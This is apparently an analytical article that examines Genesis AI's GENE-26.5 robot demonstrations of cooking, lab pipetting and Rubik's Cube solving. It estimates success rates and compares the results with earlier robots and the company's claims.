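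The recipe makes the job easier in that a broken yolk does no harm, since the robot beats the egg afterwards. Shell in the bowl matters, but Genesis AI has not said whether an attempt that leaves a fragment behind counts as a success.

A failed attempt to crack an egg cannot be undone. The robot can pick up a whisk it drops, but if it crushes an egg, it needs a new one and may also need to clean its hand, empty the bowl and wipe the worktop. Rivière and Denain raise a similar problem with cooking in general, where timing can make errors unrecoverable. For example, if a robot fumbles with the spatula for 30 seconds while the egg is in the hot pan, the egg cooks for an extra 30 seconds.

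It is unclear how much a robot needs a sense of touch to crack an egg. The roboticist Benjie Holson expected robots to need force sensors to spread peanut butter or use a key. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he said that robots from the American company Physical Intelligence had done both with cameras alone. A camera on the wrist shows how far the rubber on the fingers bends and how much the bread squashes, and the model infers the force from that. An eggshell hardly bends before it breaks, so the model would have to infer the force from the fingertips alone, and the camera would have a poor view of the fingers underneath the egg. Touch should therefore help more with an egg than with a slice of bread, but the peanut butter result suggests it may not be essential.

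### Hundreds of recordings

People wearing Genesis AI's sensor gloves and head cameras recorded tasks such as making an egg hundreds of times, according to TechRadar. Notebookcheck reports that the cooking demonstration needed several hundred recorded movements. Neither outlet says how many of the recordings were of egg cracking.

TechRadar describes the internet part of the training data as thousands of videos of people breaking eggs and making scrambled eggs. This is hard to reconcile with the technical post, which lists the demonstrated tasks among those the company kept entirely out of pre-training. Ulanoff may have used eggs only as an example of what such videos contain. Or the company may have removed its own recordings of the task but not searched a huge collection of internet video for every broken egg. If so, the small amount of robot data would be less remarkable, because pre-training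 would already have included many videos of people cracking eggs.

### The success rates and what they imply

Zhou's figures come from his interview with Business Insider. As Notebookcheck reports them, many of the individual steps succeed 90 to 95% of the time, while one-handed egg cracking and moving the sliced tomato with the knife succeed about 50 to 60% of the time. Particle.news' *Genesis AI Debuts Robotic Model GENE-26.5* gives the same numbers, names Zhou as their source, and applies the higher range to "most" of the cooking steps. (The introduction to Notebookcheck's article puts the difficult tasks at 60 to 70%. That looks like a mix-up with the robot's speed, for which the article gives the same range further down.)

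Zhou was candid in giving these figures, but they are hard to reconcile with the word "reliably" in his statement for the Genesis AI press release.

The company has not published a success rate for the whole meal, but the figures for the steps allow a rough illustration. Suppose the meal has exactly 20 steps, of which 18 succeed at the higher rate and two at the lower one. Suppose also that the steps are independent and the robot never retries. The chance of a run without any failed step is then

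$$0.90^{18} \times 0.50^{2} \approx 0.04$$

at the lower end of both ranges, and

$$0.95^{18} \times 0.60^{2} \approx 0.14$$

at the upper end. So between 4 and 14% of runs would be clean, and a typical run would include two or three failed steps.

Retrying raises the chance of success a lot. If a step succeeds with probability *p* and the robot can retry once after a failure, the step's overall chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*)². A step at 90% rises to 99%, and one at 50% rises to 75%. The table shows the result for the whole meal under several assumptions.

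| Assumption | Lower rates | Upper rates |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 4% | 14% |
| No retries, but the egg and the tomato transfer always succeed | 15% | 40% |
| No retries, but the other 18 steps always succeed | 25% | 36% |
| One retry for every step except the egg | 31% | 48% |
| One retry for every step | 47% | 67% |

The second and third rows are a little surprising because the 18 steps that each work 90 or 95% of the time lower the chance of a clean meal about as much as the two that fail half the time, and at the lower rates they lower it more. Even a robot that never broke an egg would fail to complete most meals cleanly. To complete nine meals in ten without a failed step or a retry, it would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time at every step. Some robots reach that level on simpler jobs. Rivière and Denain, who interviewed roboticists, put the reliability of commercial warehouse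 picking above 99% and possibly at 99.9%.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that steps fail independently. Failures may cluster, for instance if a camera has shifted slightly or the tomato is unusually soft. Some runs would then go badly throughout and others would go well, so the share of clean runs would be higher than in the table. Without retries, though, that share can't exceed the success rate of the hardest step, which is 50 to 60%. Errors that carry over from one step to the next could lower the overall rate if Zhou's figures come from tests in which each step began from a tidy starting position.

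The effect of retries is also uncertain. The published rates may already include second attempts, in which case the last two rows count them twice. A second attempt may also be harder than the first, because there could be egg on the fingers or half the tomato on the worktop. The robot can retry the egg only if another one is within reach and its training covered starting again, so the table has a separate row for a meal with a single egg.

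The share of runs that produce an edible omelette could be well above the share without a failed step. For example, a cube of tomato that falls off the knife may count as a failed transfer, but the meal would still be edible.

### Other robots in the kitchen

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain put cooking in their lowest category, "early research stage". They knew of robots that had made an omelette, a peanut butter sandwich and shrimp in a pan. The robot Zippy could adapt to what was in the pan and worked at roughly 60% of human speed, about as fast as GENE-26.5. But they had not found a robot that prepared its own ingredients and cooked a complete recipe such as pasta or a salad.

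The Genesis AI clip partly meets their test. The robot cuts as well as cooks, and it uses several ordinary tools in one run. It does not meet the harder requirement, which is to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations by building on recipes it already knows. Genesis AI used several hundred recordings for one omelette, and it has not shown the robot making a second dish with the same skills.

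*NEO Beta humanoid robot cooks with YouTube chef Nick DiGiovanni* reports that 1X's robot NEO Beta seasoned, flipped and butter-basted a steak in a video while an employee steered it. Even with a person steering, the robot knocked over some olive oil and needed help to turn on the burner. GENE-26.5's cooking is a much stronger result if the label "autonomous" is accurate.

Taste has received less attention. Engineers at the University of Cambridge trained a robot chef to make omelettes, and the university's *A good egg* describes the difficulty of a task in which people disagree about what counts as a good result. Genesis AI has not said how its omelette tasted.

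The closest thing to a common test is the Humanoid Olympic Games, a series of household challenges for robots that Holson began in September 2025. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the first 15 within months. According to Rivière and Denain, its success rate on the Olympic tasks averaged about 52%, with less than nine hours of training data for most of them. That is similar to Zhou's figure for the egg, but his is for a single step rather than a whole task. Most of the Olympic tasks were much shorter than cooking a meal, though.

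Holson then set harder challenges, including three with eggs, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. For bronze, a robot has to catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away. For silver, it has to cook a sunny-side-up egg and slide it onto a plate with the yolk still runny and unbroken. Holson admits that he manages the slide only two times out of three. For gold, it has to separate the yolk from the white using the shell. Entrants must send an uncut video, and the robot may take up to ten times as long as a person.

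The Genesis AI omelette would be fast enough for these events, but it would not win any of them. The silver event requires the yolk to stay intact from shell to plate, and the robot in the clip beats its egg. The gold event is harder, since the robot would have to open the shell cleanly and then pass the yolk from one half to the other without tearing it on a sharp edge. Holson adds winners to his posts as they come in. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, for example, lists a medal for IHMC Robotics in October 2025 for getting through a door in 18 seconds. His second post shows no winner for any of the egg events, though a robot may have managed one without its makers sending Holson the video they need to enter.

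## Pipetting and loading a centrifuge

The lab clip is harder to judge than the cooking clip, where anyone watching can see whether the egg opened, because a robot can make all the motions of pipetting and still put the wrong amount of liquid in the tube.

A pipette is a handheld tool for moving a set volume of liquid from one container to another. Biologists use pipettes for volumes from about one microlitre (µl), a millionth of a litre, up to several thousand. In the most common type, a piston in the handle moves air, and the air moves the liquid. The liquid stays in a disposable plastic tip and never touches the pipette itself. Part 2 of the international pipette standard ISO 8655, *Piston-operated volumetric apparatus* (2022), describes the usual routine. The user presses the piston down, dips the tip into the liquid and lets the piston rise to draw liquid in, then presses it again to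 push the liquid out.

On a manual pipette, the user's thumb presses a plunger that moves a piston. The plunger moves easily as far as a first stop, which sets the volume. Pressing harder takes it to a second stop, which blows out extra air to expel the last drop. People learn to tell the two stops apart by feel.

### From the pipette rack to the rotor

In its technical post, Genesis AI lists the steps of the workflow and says they require millimetre-level precision. The post does not specify the pipette's model or size, or whether the robot's thumb worked the plunger. In an electronic pipette, a motor moves the piston the right distance and the user only presses a button. The account below assumes a manual pipette, which is the harder case.

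The robot starts by grasping the pipette in the right pose, which for a manual one means fingers around the handle and a thumb free to reach the top. The end of a fitted tip is roughly 20 cm from the hand, so tilting the pipette by one degree in the grip moves the end about 3.5 mm. *RoboCulture* (Angers, Darvish and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a pipetting robot built from a general-purpose arm with a two-finger gripper. The gripper took hold of the pipette in a slightly different place each time, so the researchers could calculate the gripper's position exactly but not the tip's.

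To fit a tip, the robot pushes the end of the pipette into one standing in a rack. The pipette hides most of the tip from a camera above, so Angers and colleagues had their robot press the pipette onto the rim of the tip, move it in a spiral until the resistance dropped, and then push down. This worked in all 36 attempts, and the search took nine seconds on average. Genesis AI describes no programmed search, so its model presumably corrects small misalignments with movements it learned from recordings. A tip that goes on crooked may look fine but let in air, making the pipette draw too little liquid or drip.

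To draw liquid from the beaker, the robot has to press the plunger to the first stop, dip the tip a few millimetres below the surface and let the plunger rise slowly while holding the pipette steady. If it presses to the second stop before dipping, it draws too much. If it releases the plunger too fast or lifts the tip out early, it draws in air in place of some of the liquid, and if it dips too deep, extra drops cling to the outside of the tip. Cameras are of limited help because the liquid and the plastic are both clear. *Pipette* (2026), a simulated benchmark for laboratory robots, lists transparent labware among the difficulties of the work.

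The robot then lowers the tip into the tube and presses the plunger all the way down. The tube's opening is narrower than its one-centimetre cap. In a similar test, Angers and colleagues had their robot put a pipette into wells 9 mm across. It succeeded 570 times out of 576, although 38 of those times it hit the edge first and had to try again. A robot that gets the tip into the tube will still suck some of the liquid back up if it lets the plunger rise too early.

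A manual pipette usually has a separate button for ejecting the tip. The thumb has to move to it without disturbing the grip, and pressing it too soon drops the tip with the liquid still inside.

The grip for pressing the plunger is wrong for hanging the pipette on its rack, so the robot first has to turn or slide the pipette within its hand. Some fingers let go and take a new hold while the others carry the weight, and the pipette falls if they mistime this. Genesis AI mentions this step last, but the robot may well do it before closing the tube, because closing the tube normally takes both hands. In *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026), which used low-cost robot arms for 15 laboratory tasks, only three tasks required two arms, and two of those were unscrewing and tightening caps.

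One hand holds the tube still while the other sets the cap down level and screws it on. Fingers can turn a small cap only part of the way before they have to let go and grip it again. If a cap of this width tilts by six degrees, one side sits a millimetre higher, which can be enough for the thread to catch on the wrong turn, so that the cap feels tight but leaks.

A centrifuge spins tubes fast enough to separate heavier material from lighter. The robot opens it by nudging a small "open" button. This is probably the easiest step, and the main risks are missing the button or pressing the one next to it. *LabVLA* (2026), which tested several robot models on laboratory tasks, found that most of them pressed buttons successfully almost every time.

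Finally, the robot puts the tube in the rotor, the part that spins. Many rotors have slanted slots, so the tube has to go in at an angle. A second tube of equal weight also has to sit opposite it. A small tube with a millilitre of water weighs about two grams, and at 10,000 times the force of gravity it pulls outwards as hard as a 20 kg weight. Without the second tube to balance it, that pull shakes the machine on every turn. Genesis AI does not mention a second tube, closing the lid or starting the centrifuge, so the workflow it describes ends with a loaded rotor.

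### Handling the pipette and measuring the liquid

These steps all demonstrate handling. Checking whether the robot also measured correctly would require weighing the liquid it delivered over repeated trials and calculating the systematic and random errors.

Part 1 of the standard, ISO's *Piston-operated volumetric apparatus* (2022), defines both. The systematic error is how far the average delivered volume is from the volume the user selected. The random error is how much the individual deliveries vary around their own average. For *n* deliveries *Vᵢ* with the average *V̄*, and a selected volume *Vₛ*, they are

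$$e_s = \bar{V} - V_s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (V_i - \bar{V})^2}{n-1}}$$

A common size of pipette delivers up to 1,000 µl, or one millilitre. According to Eppendorf's *Change of measurement values according to ISO8655:2022*, the standard allows single-channel pipettes of this size a systematic error of 0.8% (8 µl) and a random error of 0.3% (3 µl). A drop of 8 µl is about 2.5 mm across.

Suppose two robots each deliver 1,000 µl of water five times, and an engineer weighs every delivery and divides by the density of water.

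| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries (µl) | 988, 991, 989, 993, 989 | 985, 1012, 998, 1015, 990 |
| Average | 990 | 1,000 |
| Systematic error (limit 8) | −10, fails | 0, passes |
| Random error (limit 3) | 2.0, passes | 13.2, fails |

Two robots could look perfect on video and still make different pipetting errors. Robot A makes the same error every time, perhaps because it leaves a drop in the tip, and an engineer could correct for it. Robot B dispenses the right volume on average but is unreliable in any single tube, perhaps because it fits each tip slightly differently.

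The limits are proportionally looser for small volumes. Gilson's *Updated ISO 8655 Guidelines for Pipette Calibration and Testing* explains that the 8 µl limit applies at every setting of a 1,000 µl pipette, so one set to 100 µl can be off by 8% and still pass. Gilson allows its own pipettes an error of only 3 µl at that setting.

Some kinds of clumsiness matter much more than others. The Scientist's *Accurate and Consistent Serial Dilutions Made Easy*, a promotional article for a pipetting robot, blames human error on the angle of the pipette, among other things. The angle does have an effect, because the weight of the liquid in the tip stretches the air above it, and the pipette draws a little less as a result. The shortfall is roughly

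$$\Delta V \approx V_{air}\,\frac{\rho g h}{p}$$

where *V*ₐᵢᵣ is the volume of trapped air, *h* the height of the liquid, *ρ* its density, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *p* the air pressure. With 2,000 µl of air and 4 cm of water this comes to nearly 8 µl, which the manufacturer allows for by adjusting the pipette. But tilting the pipette by 30 degrees changes the height by only 13%, so the robot would draw about 1 µl too much. A leftover drop does more damage. The developers of a low-cost pipetting robot put such drops at 5 to 20 µl in *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026).

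Their robot also shows that a robot can operate a pipette without measuring accurately. It presses the plunger with motorised actuators, which in an early version stayed on for the wrong length of time. The robot drew and dispensed liquid, but delivered 8 to 59% too much. After recalibration, the average volume delivered was within 2% of the target for volumes from 200 to 1,000 µl. The random error was still 1.1 to 4.5%, well above the 0.3% that ISO allows for a 1,000 µl pipette.

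Genesis AI has published no comparable figures for the lab clip. Neither its technical post nor its press release, where the company describes "high-precision lab experiments", gives a delivered volume, a contamination test or a measure of repeatability. The company may have weighed the tubes without publishing the results. So far, the only precision it has shown is in where the robot puts things.

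Repeated runs would reveal problems that a single run can't. According to the ISO standard, heat from the user's hand makes a pipette deliver progressively less liquid over a series. A robot hand's motors also warm up. Detecting contamination also requires more than one liquid or a sensitive test. Angers and colleagues left six wells without yeast in a 15-hour experiment, and nothing grew in them, which suggests that the robot had not carried cells into them.

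### Other robots at the laboratory bench

Most automated pipetting uses machines without hands. A frame carries the pipette over plates in known positions, and a motor drives the piston. *PANDA-film* (2026) describes one such machine, which delivered an average of 9.7 µl when set to 10 µl, with a standard deviation of 0.8 µl. Its bottles have magnetic caps that the machine lifts straight off, so it doesn't have to handle screw caps.

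Even a fixed machine can measure inaccurately. In *Pitfalls and Inherent Biases in Liquid Handling Robotics*, Hambidge, Corless and colleagues (2026) found a systematic error of 10% in an automated workflow, which they detected only by measuring the results. They reduced it to below 3.5% by adjusting the syringe speed, among other things. The uncertainty was then about the same as for samples prepared by hand, and set-up took one hour instead of seven hours of weighing.

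General-purpose arms can match people at measuring liquids if they have the right tool. Angers and colleagues gave theirs a motorised pipette they had designed for a robot gripper. At 1 millilitre, it had a systematic error of −0.49% and a random error of 0.58%. They compare these errors with limits of 6% and 3%, which apply because the pipette can hold 10 millilitres. Under the stricter limits for a 1,000 µl pipette, it would pass on systematic error but fail on random error. Four experienced people did the same test with ordinary pipettes. Their results varied about as much as the robot's at 0.2 and 1 millilitre, and more at 5 millilitres.

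The same robot grew yeast for 15 hours. It photographed the wells every five minutes, and when the yeast in a well had stopped growing, it used a new pipette tip to move some of it to fresh wells. A person prepared the first plate, and the researchers told the robot to divide the slowest group early because time was running out.

The closest match to the Genesis AI workflow is *DexBioLab* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark with many of the same steps. The researchers trained four robot models on each task and gave each model 300 attempts. The table compares their results with those from Angers and colleagues and from *BioAgent* (2026), a system that learns laboratory skills one at a time, with 50 trials for each skill.

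| Step | Four models in simulation (Wu and colleagues) | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a tip | 2.7–20.7% | 36 of 36 (Angers and colleagues) |
| Draw liquid with a pipette | 0–4.7% | 50 of 50 (*BioAgent*) |
| Tighten a cap | 0–0.7% | 42 of 50, with a capping machine (*BioAgent*) |
| Put a tube in the centrifuge | 0–1% | no figure |
| Close the centrifuge lid | 30–100% | no figure |

The models in the simulation could push a lid shut but mostly failed when they had to line up small parts. The tests were demanding partly because the positions of objects changed between attempts, and to load the centrifuge the robot had to find the slot opposite a tube already there. It also had to handle the cap with two simple arms instead of humanlike hands. The simulator does not reproduce liquids faithfully, so even a success at drawing liquid shows only that the robot handled the equipment correctly,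 not that it drew the right volume.

These results make the Genesis AI clip more impressive. A robot with the best simulated success rates would fit a tip, draw the liquid, tighten the cap and load the tube, all in one run, in fewer than one in a million attempts. GENE-26.5 must be far better than that on its own equipment, though the objects may have been in nearly the same places each time.

The systems in the right-hand column succeed largely because their equipment suits a robot. Genesis AI took the opposite approach, and its lab clip shows a robot hand using a pipette. Other researchers had also been aiming for this. Osaka University (2025) describes a robot with a pipette built into its arm, but gives the ultimate goal as a robot with a standard hand that picks up different pipettes.

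### When a laboratory would want a humanlike hand

A hand is a poor choice for pipetting large numbers of identical samples. At ten seconds per well, a robot with a single pipette would need more than an hour to fill a 384-well plate, while fixed machines can fill many wells at once. OpenAI used plates of this size when its GPT-5 model designed experiments for the automated laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. According to Michigan Public (2026), the laboratory ran more than 30,000 experiments in six months, and most of its robots do not look human and work inside glass enclosures.

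The case for a hand is stronger in a research laboratory where the work changes every week. Angers and colleagues point out that common pipetting machines still need people to load plates and fetch liquids, and that most can only pipette straight down, which makes it hard to keep bubbles out of thick liquids. Larger systems do more of the work but are too expensive for most laboratories and too specialised for changing experiments. The tubes, caps and centrifuges in such a laboratory are made for human hands. A robot that could use this equipment would save the cost of replacing it, and could do the carrying, opening and loading between machines.

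A laboratory could give the robot an electronic pipette, which measures the liquid, so the hand would only have to hold the pipette in the right place and press a button. The laboratory would still have to weigh some of the dispensed samples, because a loose tip or an air bubble makes the volume wrong even when the motor works well.

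## Solving a Rubik's Cube with two hands

In the Rubik's Cube demonstration, ordinary software finds the moves, and the robot has to turn the faces without dropping or jamming the cube.

### Finding the moves

A standard cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, but free software can find a short solution to any of them almost instantly. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a one-handed robot built at OpenAI. The team used an existing program, the Kociemba solver, to find the moves, and wrote that the problem they worked on was sensing and control.

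A solver takes the colours of all 54 stickers and returns a list of moves. In the usual notation, R is a clockwise quarter turn of the right face, R′ is the same turn anticlockwise and R2 is a half turn. Each of the six faces has these three turns, so there are 18 possible moves. No cube needs more than 20 moves, a proven maximum that Yang, Lancaster and colleagues (2022) cite in *Benchmarking Robot Manipulation with the Rubik's Cube*. If a half turn counts as two moves, the maximum is 26. The fastest human solvers use around 50, according to Fan and Yuan (2025) in *Structured Task Solving via Modular Embodied Intelligence*, because they use methods designed for speed rather than the fewest moves.

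Genesis AI describes its method in one sentence of the technical post. An external solver generates "closed-loop action commands on the fly", the system translates them into language instructions, and the model carries them out.

Suppose the solver outputs R as the first move. The system converts it into an instruction such as "turn the right face clockwise" (the company has not published the wording). GENE-26.5 receives this along with the current camera images and generates the arm and finger movements. The solver then takes the new state of the cube and outputs the next move. If the robot has turned the wrong layer, the solver can work out a new solution from there. "Closed-loop" normally means that the result of each action affects the choice of the next, as it does here.

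The model therefore needs very little information about the puzzle. It has to follow perhaps 18 different instructions, and it would turn the right face the same way whether the cube was nearly solved or thoroughly scrambled. No person steers the robot, but the solver works out which face to turn, so the model doesn't do that part of the "coordinated, high-speed reasoning" that the task requires according to the Genesis AI press release.

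The closest earlier system is probably Fan and Yuan's, which solved the cube in 79% of attempts with a single seven-jointed arm. As with GENE-26.5, a solver found the moves, because language models of the time tended to give vague or invalid ones. A language model then wrote code for each move, and a conventional motion planner worked out the arm's path. GENE-26.5 takes the place of both the language model and the planner, turning an instruction directly into movement.

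### Knowing where the colours are

Genesis AI does not say how the solver learns the state of the cube. Determining the state is difficult because a camera can see at most three faces at a time and the robot's fingers cover parts of those.

Other researchers have used different methods to determine the cube's state. In *Solving a Giant Rubik's Cube with a Quadruped Robot* (Amiet, Sánchez-Blanco Repgen and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot walked most of the way around a 40 cm cube and flipped it once, so that its camera saw every sticker. *FINGR* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used several cameras to track coded markers on a small cube. For its best results, the OpenAI team used a cube with sensors inside and started from a known arrangement.

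Genesis AI could have used any of these methods, or an engineer could have typed in the starting position. Its software could even have tracked the cube's position by assuming that every turn worked. In that case, a single slipped layer would have made every later instruction wrong, and the control would not really have been closed-loop. The company's wording suggests that something checked the cube between moves, but that could have been done with a camera, markers or sensors in the cube.

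The post also doesn't name the solver, and it gives no number of attempts, success rate or solving time.

### One face turn

Yang and colleagues used a cube 5.7 cm wide, so each of its three layers is 1.9 cm thick. To turn the right face, the left hand has to hold the left and middle layers while the right hand grips only the right one. The middle layer may turn too if the left hand holds only the left layer, and the right face can't turn if the left hand's fingers reach across all three. Yang and colleagues put the limit for error in a hand's position at half the thickness of a layer, so being off by about a centimetre is enough to spoil the move.

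The turn also has to finish at the right angle. If the right face stops five degrees short of a quarter turn, the ends of its rows are about 2.5 mm out of line with the rest of the cube. The left face can still turn because it is parallel to the right one, but the top, bottom, front and back faces all share pieces with the misaligned layer. When the robot tries to turn one of them, the pieces catch on each other, and pushing harder may twist the whole cube out of the hand.

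Real cubes tolerate slight misalignment. The pieces have rounded corners and the mechanism gives slightly, so a layer that is nearly straight often snaps into place. Cube makers call this forgiveness, and it varies from one cube model to another. The first simulated cube that Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI used had sharp-edged pieces and jammed too easily, so they trimmed the edges by about 1.4 mm. Their robot learned to straighten the layers before starting the next turn.

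The robot's next step depends on which face it has to turn. To turn the left face, the hands can swap roles, so that the right one holds the cube and the left one turns. The top face is harder to turn because both hands are gripping the sides, with their fingers across the top layer. The robot can move some fingers out of the way and push the top layer with one of them. Or it can rotate the whole cube until the top face is where the right face was, which requires one hand to hold the cube while the other lets go and regrips.

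Even repeating the same turn may require a new grip, because a wrist can't keep rotating in one direction. After a quarter turn, the hand usually has to let go and rotate back. The press release mentions "precise wrist control", which suggests that the robot turned at least some layers by rotating its wrist instead of flicking them with a finger the way fast human solvers do.

A table would make all this easier, because the robot could put the cube down, let the flat surface straighten it, and pick it up from a better side. Liang and colleagues' robot did this in nine of its ten solves. According to Genesis AI's press release, the company's robot worked continuously in the air, where each new grip starts with any error left by the last one. Yang and colleagues found that when their robot located the cube once and then worked without further sensing, such errors built up, and after five turns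 its estimate of the cube's position was largely wrong.

### How reliable each move has to be

Assume, as for the cooking steps, that moves fail independently and the robot never retries. For an even chance of completing a 20-move solution, the success rate *p* of each move then has to satisfy

$$p^{20} = 0.5, \qquad p = 0.5^{1/20} \approx 0.966$$

So a robot that gets 96.6% of its moves right would solve a cube of maximum difficulty only half the time.

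This calculation leaves out the regrips, any of which could also fail. OpenAI's robot could turn only the top face reliably, so it had to flip the cube to bring another face to the top before turning it. The full test sequence had 26 quarter turns and 17 flips, or 43 steps.

| Success per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 43 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% | 11% |
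| 96.6% | 50% | 23% |
| 99% | 82% | 65% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 81% |

Unlike a mistake with an egg, a wrong turn of the cube does no lasting damage, and if the error is detected, the solver can plan from the new position. In Liang and colleagues' ten solves, the robot completed 181 of 185 planned turns, or 97.8%. At that rate, a robot that couldn't recover from errors would have about a two-thirds chance of completing a solution of average length. The robot solved the cube all ten times because the system checked the result, straightened layers where necessary and replanned.

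This is a good reason for Genesis AI to use a closed loop. It also means that viewers can learn little about the success rate of individual turns from a video of a completed solve, since the robot could have made several mistakes and corrected them. Replanning doesn't help if the robot drops the cube and cannot pick it up again.

### OpenAI's one-handed robot

Genesis AI calls OpenAI's 2019 system a key milestone. That system used a single Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial robot hand with five fingers and 20 motor-driven joints, mounted in a frame with three cameras. A motion capture system tracked the fingertips.

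The robot's program learned entirely in simulation through reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting itself to earn more reward. It gained five points for each completed turn or flip and lost 20 for dropping the cube. Over several months, it accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

No simulator matches a real hand and cube exactly, so the researchers varied the simulation. They started with one version based on measurements of the real robot. Whenever the program did well enough, the software widened the range of conditions, a method the team called automatic domain randomization. Eventually the cube could be from 4.9 to 6.6 cm wide, and gravity could be 40% weaker or stronger than on Earth. The program also had a memory, so it could adjust to the particular hand and cube as it went. In simulation, its flips became faster over the first few attempts and slowed again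 when the researchers wiped its memory.

Akkaya and colleagues tested each version of the system in ten trials on the real hand, always with the same sequence of moves. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which takes the same turns as solving it but saved the researchers from setting up a scrambled cube each time. A trial ended if the hand dropped the cube or spent more than 128 seconds on one step.

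| Training | How the system sensed the face angles | Completed half the sequence | Completed all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range of conditions, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Widening range, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Widening range, several months | Sensors in the cube | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best version | Sensors in the cube | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
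| Best version | Cameras | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The cameras located the cube as a whole in every version. In the last row they also had to measure the angle of each face, so the researchers cut a corner off each centre sticker to make this possible.

OpenAI announced that the robot solved the cube 60% of the time, and 20% of the time for a maximally difficult scramble. The 60% applies to solutions with 15 quarter turns. Almost every scramble needs fewer than the maximum of 26, so the rate for an ordinary one probably lies between the two figures. The 20% also comes from only ten trials, and two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56%. Completing 43 steps in two trials out of ten corresponds to a success rate of around 96% per step, so the overall rate is a poor measure of how well the robot makes individual turns.

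The robot could work under conditions it had not encountered in training, at least for several moves at a time. It kept going while wearing a rubber glove, with some fingers tied together, and while a researcher poked it with a toy giraffe. But it could only manipulate the cube, as *Cube Controversy* pointed out in 2019. The article also noted criticism that OpenAI's presentation led the public to see incremental work as revolutionary.

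### What has followed

Liang and colleagues later trained a policy on 435 successful turns that a person had performed by controlling the robot hand with a glove. The recordings lasted about 30 minutes in total, compared with the 13,000 simulated years OpenAI used. Their policy generates movements from noise, much as GENE-26.5 does. A basic version succeeded in 79.7% of 300 turns. The researchers raised this to 99% by giving the policy the cube's position relative to each fingertip and by training it to predict upcoming contact forces and the next movements of the layer and fingers.

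Liang and colleagues needed only half an hour of robot data and did not pre-train their policy on human data, which makes Genesis AI's figure of less than an hour of robot data for most difficult skills look less surprising. But their task was easier. Their cube had only two layers in each direction, the policy had to learn just two kinds of turn, and the thumb and middle finger stayed still to hold the cube. A turn counted as successful if it ended within 15 degrees of the target. The average solve took 137 seconds.

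The four-legged robot had to learn to pin the bottom layer with one foot while pushing the two layers above it with the other. Neither action is much use alone, since pushing without pinning just moves the whole cube. Amiet and colleagues therefore had the simulator hold the cube in place at first, then gradually reduced this help as the robot improved. The real robot solved the cube in all three reported runs, each taking eight to nine minutes.

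*Solving Rubik's Cube with Bimanual Robot Hands* also used a general-purpose robot model for two-handed work. The project trained GR00T N1.5 on about 120 recordings and got a simulated humanoid robot to grasp and turn a 2×2×2 cube.

### Whether it was the first

Two-armed robots had been turning Rubik's Cubes for years before the GENE-26.5 demonstration. Genesis AI writes that, to the best of its knowledge, no "general-purpose bimanual robotic system" had previously solved one. The only earlier robot it names is OpenAI's, which had one hand.

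The strongest counterexample is the PR2, a two-armed research robot with simple grippers. In a journal paper accepted in December 2019, more than six years before the Genesis AI videos, Yang and colleagues proposed a benchmark in which a robot picks up an ordinary cube from a table and performs a prescribed sequence of turns. With distance sensors on its fingertips, the PR2 completed five different 20-turn sequences in a row, averaging about seven minutes each. It also completed a single 100-turn sequence in 37 minutes.

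Yang and colleagues point out that a robot able to complete 20 turns is accurate enough to solve any cube. They did not have the PR2 read an unknown scramble and solve it. It would still be a rather weak defence for Genesis AI to argue that the PR2 never solved a cube, because OpenAI's measured trials also followed a prescribed sequence and adding a solver is relatively easy. Reading the stickers is harder, but Genesis AI hasn't said whether its own robot did that.

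Other candidates include two industrial arms that their maker, Universal Robots, programmed to solve the cube together, according to *Cube Controversy*. Yang and colleagues also describe a two-armed robot from 2007 by Zieliński and colleagues, which located the cube and identified its colours by camera. Its trough-shaped fingers fitted the corners of the cube, which may put it outside Genesis AI's comparison, because the company excludes robots with "specially-designed mechanical fixtures". Zieliński and colleagues did not report how well the whole system performed.

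Genesis AI's claim to be first looks wrong, or at best doubtful, if "general-purpose" describes the machine, because the PR2 and the industrial arms were not built for puzzles. The claim is much stronger if the term describes the learned model. The PR2 followed a program written specifically for turning cubes, and OpenAI's policy handled only the cube. GENE-26.5 used the same weights to cook and to pipette, and none of the earlier two-armed robots did anything comparable.

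GENE-26.5 was fine-tuned and did not solve the cube zero-shot, though a stricter test of a general-purpose robot might require that. Fan and Yuan's one-armed system came closer to zero-shot because it used no demonstrations, but it included a module built specifically for solving cubes.

The company has a weaker case on speed. In 2018, Higo and colleagues presented a robot hand with a high-speed camera that could turn a Rubik's Cube sideways, tip it over and rotate its top layer, all in less than a second. Yang and colleagues report that the hand kept this up for 30 seconds in seven of ten trials. It worked alone, with the cube resting on a surface, so the result does not contradict the claim about two-handed solving. But it shows that multi-fingered hands could handle a cube very quickly long before GENE-26.5.

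### Machines built only for the cube

In December 2026 a machine from Mitsubishi Electric solved a cube in 0.081 seconds, according to Qué!'s *Un robot resuelve el cubo Rubik en 0,081 segundos* (2026). Life.ru's *Кручу-верчу, рекорд побить хочу* (2026) gives the machine's name as TOKUFASTbot Ver.2. If the solution took the full 20 moves, the machine averaged about four milliseconds per move.

Fast cube-solving machines usually have a motor attached to each of the six faces. The frame holds the cube throughout, so the machine never has to pick it up or change its grip between turns. Engineers can concentrate on reading the colours quickly, choosing a good solution and stopping each motor at exactly the right angle. Peter Welinder, who worked on OpenAI's robot, called these machines "very purpose-built" in De Maesschalck's *One-handed OpenAI robot solves Rubik's Cube* (2019).

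The records set by fast cube-solving machines measure how quickly motors can turn a cube that is already fixed in place. A robot hand has to hold a loose cube while turning its layers, and holding it is most of the difficulty. The fast machines grip the cube so securely and turn it so quickly that its strength now limits their speed, according to Qué!.

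## Piano playing as a test of the control system

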